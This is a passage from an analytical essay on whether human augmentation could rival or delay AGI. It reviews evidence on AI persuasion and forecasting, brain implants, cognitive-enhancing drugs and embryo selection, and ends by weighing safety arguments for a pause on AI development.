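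In a further experiment, the AI and canvassers from a fundraising firm asked people to give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for the canvassers. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already objected to a similar test with a £20 bonus because people often give to charity willingly. Changing one's opinion of a policy is not acting against one's own interest either, so their prediction about persuasion, as they worded it, remains untested. A broader claim, that expert persuaders can match AI, looks wrong for text conversations between strangers.

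The effects also faded. In the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect on donations after about four and a half months.

Forecasting is a closer test of the wording. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), which runs forecasting tournaments, said that its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI but projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute found AI about level with superforecasters on the institute's own questions. On 5 September, an AI won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The winner's developer had spent less than 150 hours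 and about $2,000 on it.

This does not yet refute the prediction. The people who entered may not have been the best available, the questions covered only about four months, and some were about oil prices or disease rather than geopolitics. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, compares such tournaments to exhibition matches. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that experts think AI still trails the top superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the stock market. A fair test would compare AI with a trained team that has its own tools, and only on geopolitical questions.

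A tie would still weaken the sixth premise, because cost matters too. According to the Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one company's AI takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. Many human forecasters already use AI for their research, so they are augmented people. It is much less certain that they will still be adding anything in five years.

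Software at least reaches people quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024. Most used it rarely, so it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours, and its effect had room to grow.

### Devices connected to the brain

A faster connection between brain and computer might make people better partners for AI, which Elon Musk says is a long-term aim of his company Neuralink. So far, researchers have tested implants mainly in people with paralysis or other serious conditions. A group of American universities called BrainGate has run trials since 2004. Neuralink gave its first participant an implant in January 2024 and reported 21 participants two years later.

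The best results come from decoding speech. Electrodes record activity in the brain areas that control the mouth and throat while a person tries to talk, and software turns the signals into words. Two American teams reported in 2023 that women who could no longer speak intelligibly reached 62 and 78 words a minute, though the software got about a quarter of the words wrong. In 2024, Nicholas Card and colleagues reported about 97% accuracy for a man with motor neurone disease, at roughly 32 words a minute.

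For people who have lost their speech, this is a great improvement. But ordinary conversation runs at about 150 words a minute, so a healthy person would gain nothing from the device. Cursor control is closer to normal performance. Neuralink's first participant reached 8 bits per second on a test of speed and accuracy, compared with about 10 for the company's engineers using a mouse.

A better connection between brain and computer may not be enough to take people beyond normal ability. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people express only about 10 bits per second in activities such as typing and playing video games, although their senses take in about a billion. If thinking is the slow part, getting thoughts out of the brain faster would not help much. Even if an implant doubled typing speed, a researcher who spends a quarter of the day typing would save only an eighth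 of the day.

An implant that improved thinking itself would be more useful. In 2018, Robert Hampson and colleagues stimulated the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, in patterns based on each person's own brain activity. The participants did about 35% better on memory tests. They were epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons, and many such patients have memory problems. No published trial appears to show that an implant can make a healthy person better at intellectual work.

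Implants would also spread slowly. American regulators approved the first cochlear implant, which restores some hearing, in 1984, and the worldwide total did not reach a million until about 2022. Brain surgery can cause bleeding and infection, risks that a person with paralysis may reasonably accept but a healthy researcher probably would not.

### Drugs and embryo selection

Existing drugs do little to improve healthy people's mental performance. A 2020 review by Carl Roberts and colleagues found average improvements on mental tests of 0.12 standard deviations for modafinil and 0.21 for methylphenidate (Ritalin). Both gains are much smaller than those in the experiments with AI, although the tasks were different.

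Embryo selection could have a larger effect, but only on the next generation. During fertility treatment, a clinic takes a few cells from each embryo and reads their DNA. A company then adds up the small statistical effects of many genetic variants to produce a polygenic score for a trait, and the parents choose an embryo partly on that basis. For IQ, the expected gain over a random embryo is approximately

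gain = 15 × m × √(R²/2)

Here 15 is the standard deviation of IQ, and R² is the share of the variation in IQ that the score predicts across the population. The 2 is there because embryos from the same parents have only about half as much genetic variation as the population. The factor m is how many standard deviations the best of several embryos is likely to be above their average, which is about 1.16 for five embryos and 1.54 for ten.

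If a genetic score explains 5% of the variance in IQ (an R² of 5%), choosing the highest-scoring of five embryos gives a gain of about 2.8 IQ points. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points in 2019. With an R² of 16%, the gain would be 4.9 points from five embryos and 6.5 from ten. The Guardian reported in 2024 that an American company, Heliospect, was advertising a gain of more than six points. In 2014, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated that choosing from ten embryos could give 11.5 points, assuming a score that captured nearly all the relevant genetic variation.

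Critics think the real gains will be smaller. Parents pass on both their genes and their home environment, so part of a score's apparent accuracy comes from upbringing, which does not help to distinguish between siblings. If upbringing accounts for half of R², the gain falls by about 29%. Most scores also work less well for people without European ancestry. Many patients have fewer than five usable embryos, and the chosen one may not lead to a birth. Some variants associated with longer education are also associated with psychiatric conditions. Nobody has yet followed selected children to adulthood to check the predictions, and the American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics has advised against offering this kind of screening.

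Few people would benefit even if the higher estimates were right. About 95,000 American children a year are born through IVF. If a tenth of their parents selected embryos for intelligence and the resulting 9,500 children each gained five IQ points, the expected number of them with an IQ above 145 would rise from about 13 to 36 a year, assuming their scores would otherwise have matched the distribution in the general population. An extra 23 such people a year could not do all the work that people want AGI for.

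Embryo selection would also take decades to produce researchers. A child selected now will be born in 2027 and could start doing research in about 2048, or in the 2050s after a doctorate. That is close to the Forecasting Research Institute's median date for AGI and much later than Metaculus's median of October 2032. Scientists may eventually be able to make eggs and sperm from stem cells and select over several generations in a laboratory, with much larger gains. Nobody can do this safely in humans yet, so developing it would add years to the two decades a child needs to grow up. Embryo selection can therefore replace AGI only if something else holds AGI back.

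### Does augmentation delay AGI or bring it closer?

Augmentation could weaken the demand for AGI. A doctor with excellent software might find treatments that it would otherwise have taken an AGI to find, and a company that could get such work from its own staff would have less reason to pay for a system that replaced them. Governments might also accept limits on AGI more readily if their scientists were becoming more productive every year.

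But AI researchers can use the same tools, as Engelbart would have recommended. The benefit has been hard to measure. In a 2025 experiment, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI tools on 246 programming tasks. The 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with the tools, although they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. In a follow-up with newer tools, reported in February 2026, developers from the first experiment took about 18% less time with AI, but the margin of error included no effect. Many developers had also become unwilling to work without AI, which probably biased the result. METR's November estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast with AI suggests a much larger effect, though it includes work that AI does with little human help.

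If augmentation speeds up all work equally, everything happens sooner but in the same order. Suppose people working at their current speed would need 20 years to meet most of the needs that AGI is meant to meet, and AGI is 10 years away. Doubling everyone's speed would cut these to 10 and 5 years, and AGI would still come first. For augmented people to meet those needs before AGI arrives in this example, their other work would have to speed up more than twice as much as AI research. At present, software augmentation probably speeds up AI research more than other work, because it helps most with programming, which is a large part of that research. Clinical trials and construction still take a long time.

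Some people want augmentation to come before AGI because they expect AGI to be dangerous. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue for an international halt to the development of more powerful AI. They suggest raising human intelligence so that people can eventually work out how to build it safely. On this view, augmented people would help make AGI safe rather than replace it. If no one else could make it safe, having augmented people a year earlier would be almost as valuable as delaying AGI by a year.

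Smarter people could also build dangerous AGI sooner, but Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* (2014) that greater intelligence should help more with safety than with building AI. Developers can often improve AI by trial and error, but they may have to foresee a catastrophic failure because they might not get a second chance. His argument is plausible for people who want to work on safety, but gifted researchers would choose their own careers, and many might build AI instead because AI companies pay very well.

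The plan also depends on timing. If it relies on embryo selection, a halt that began today would have to last more than twenty years for the first selected children to be able to contribute. The longest pauses by AI companies so far have lasted weeks. Software augmentation is available now, but most of it comes from companies trying to build AGI.
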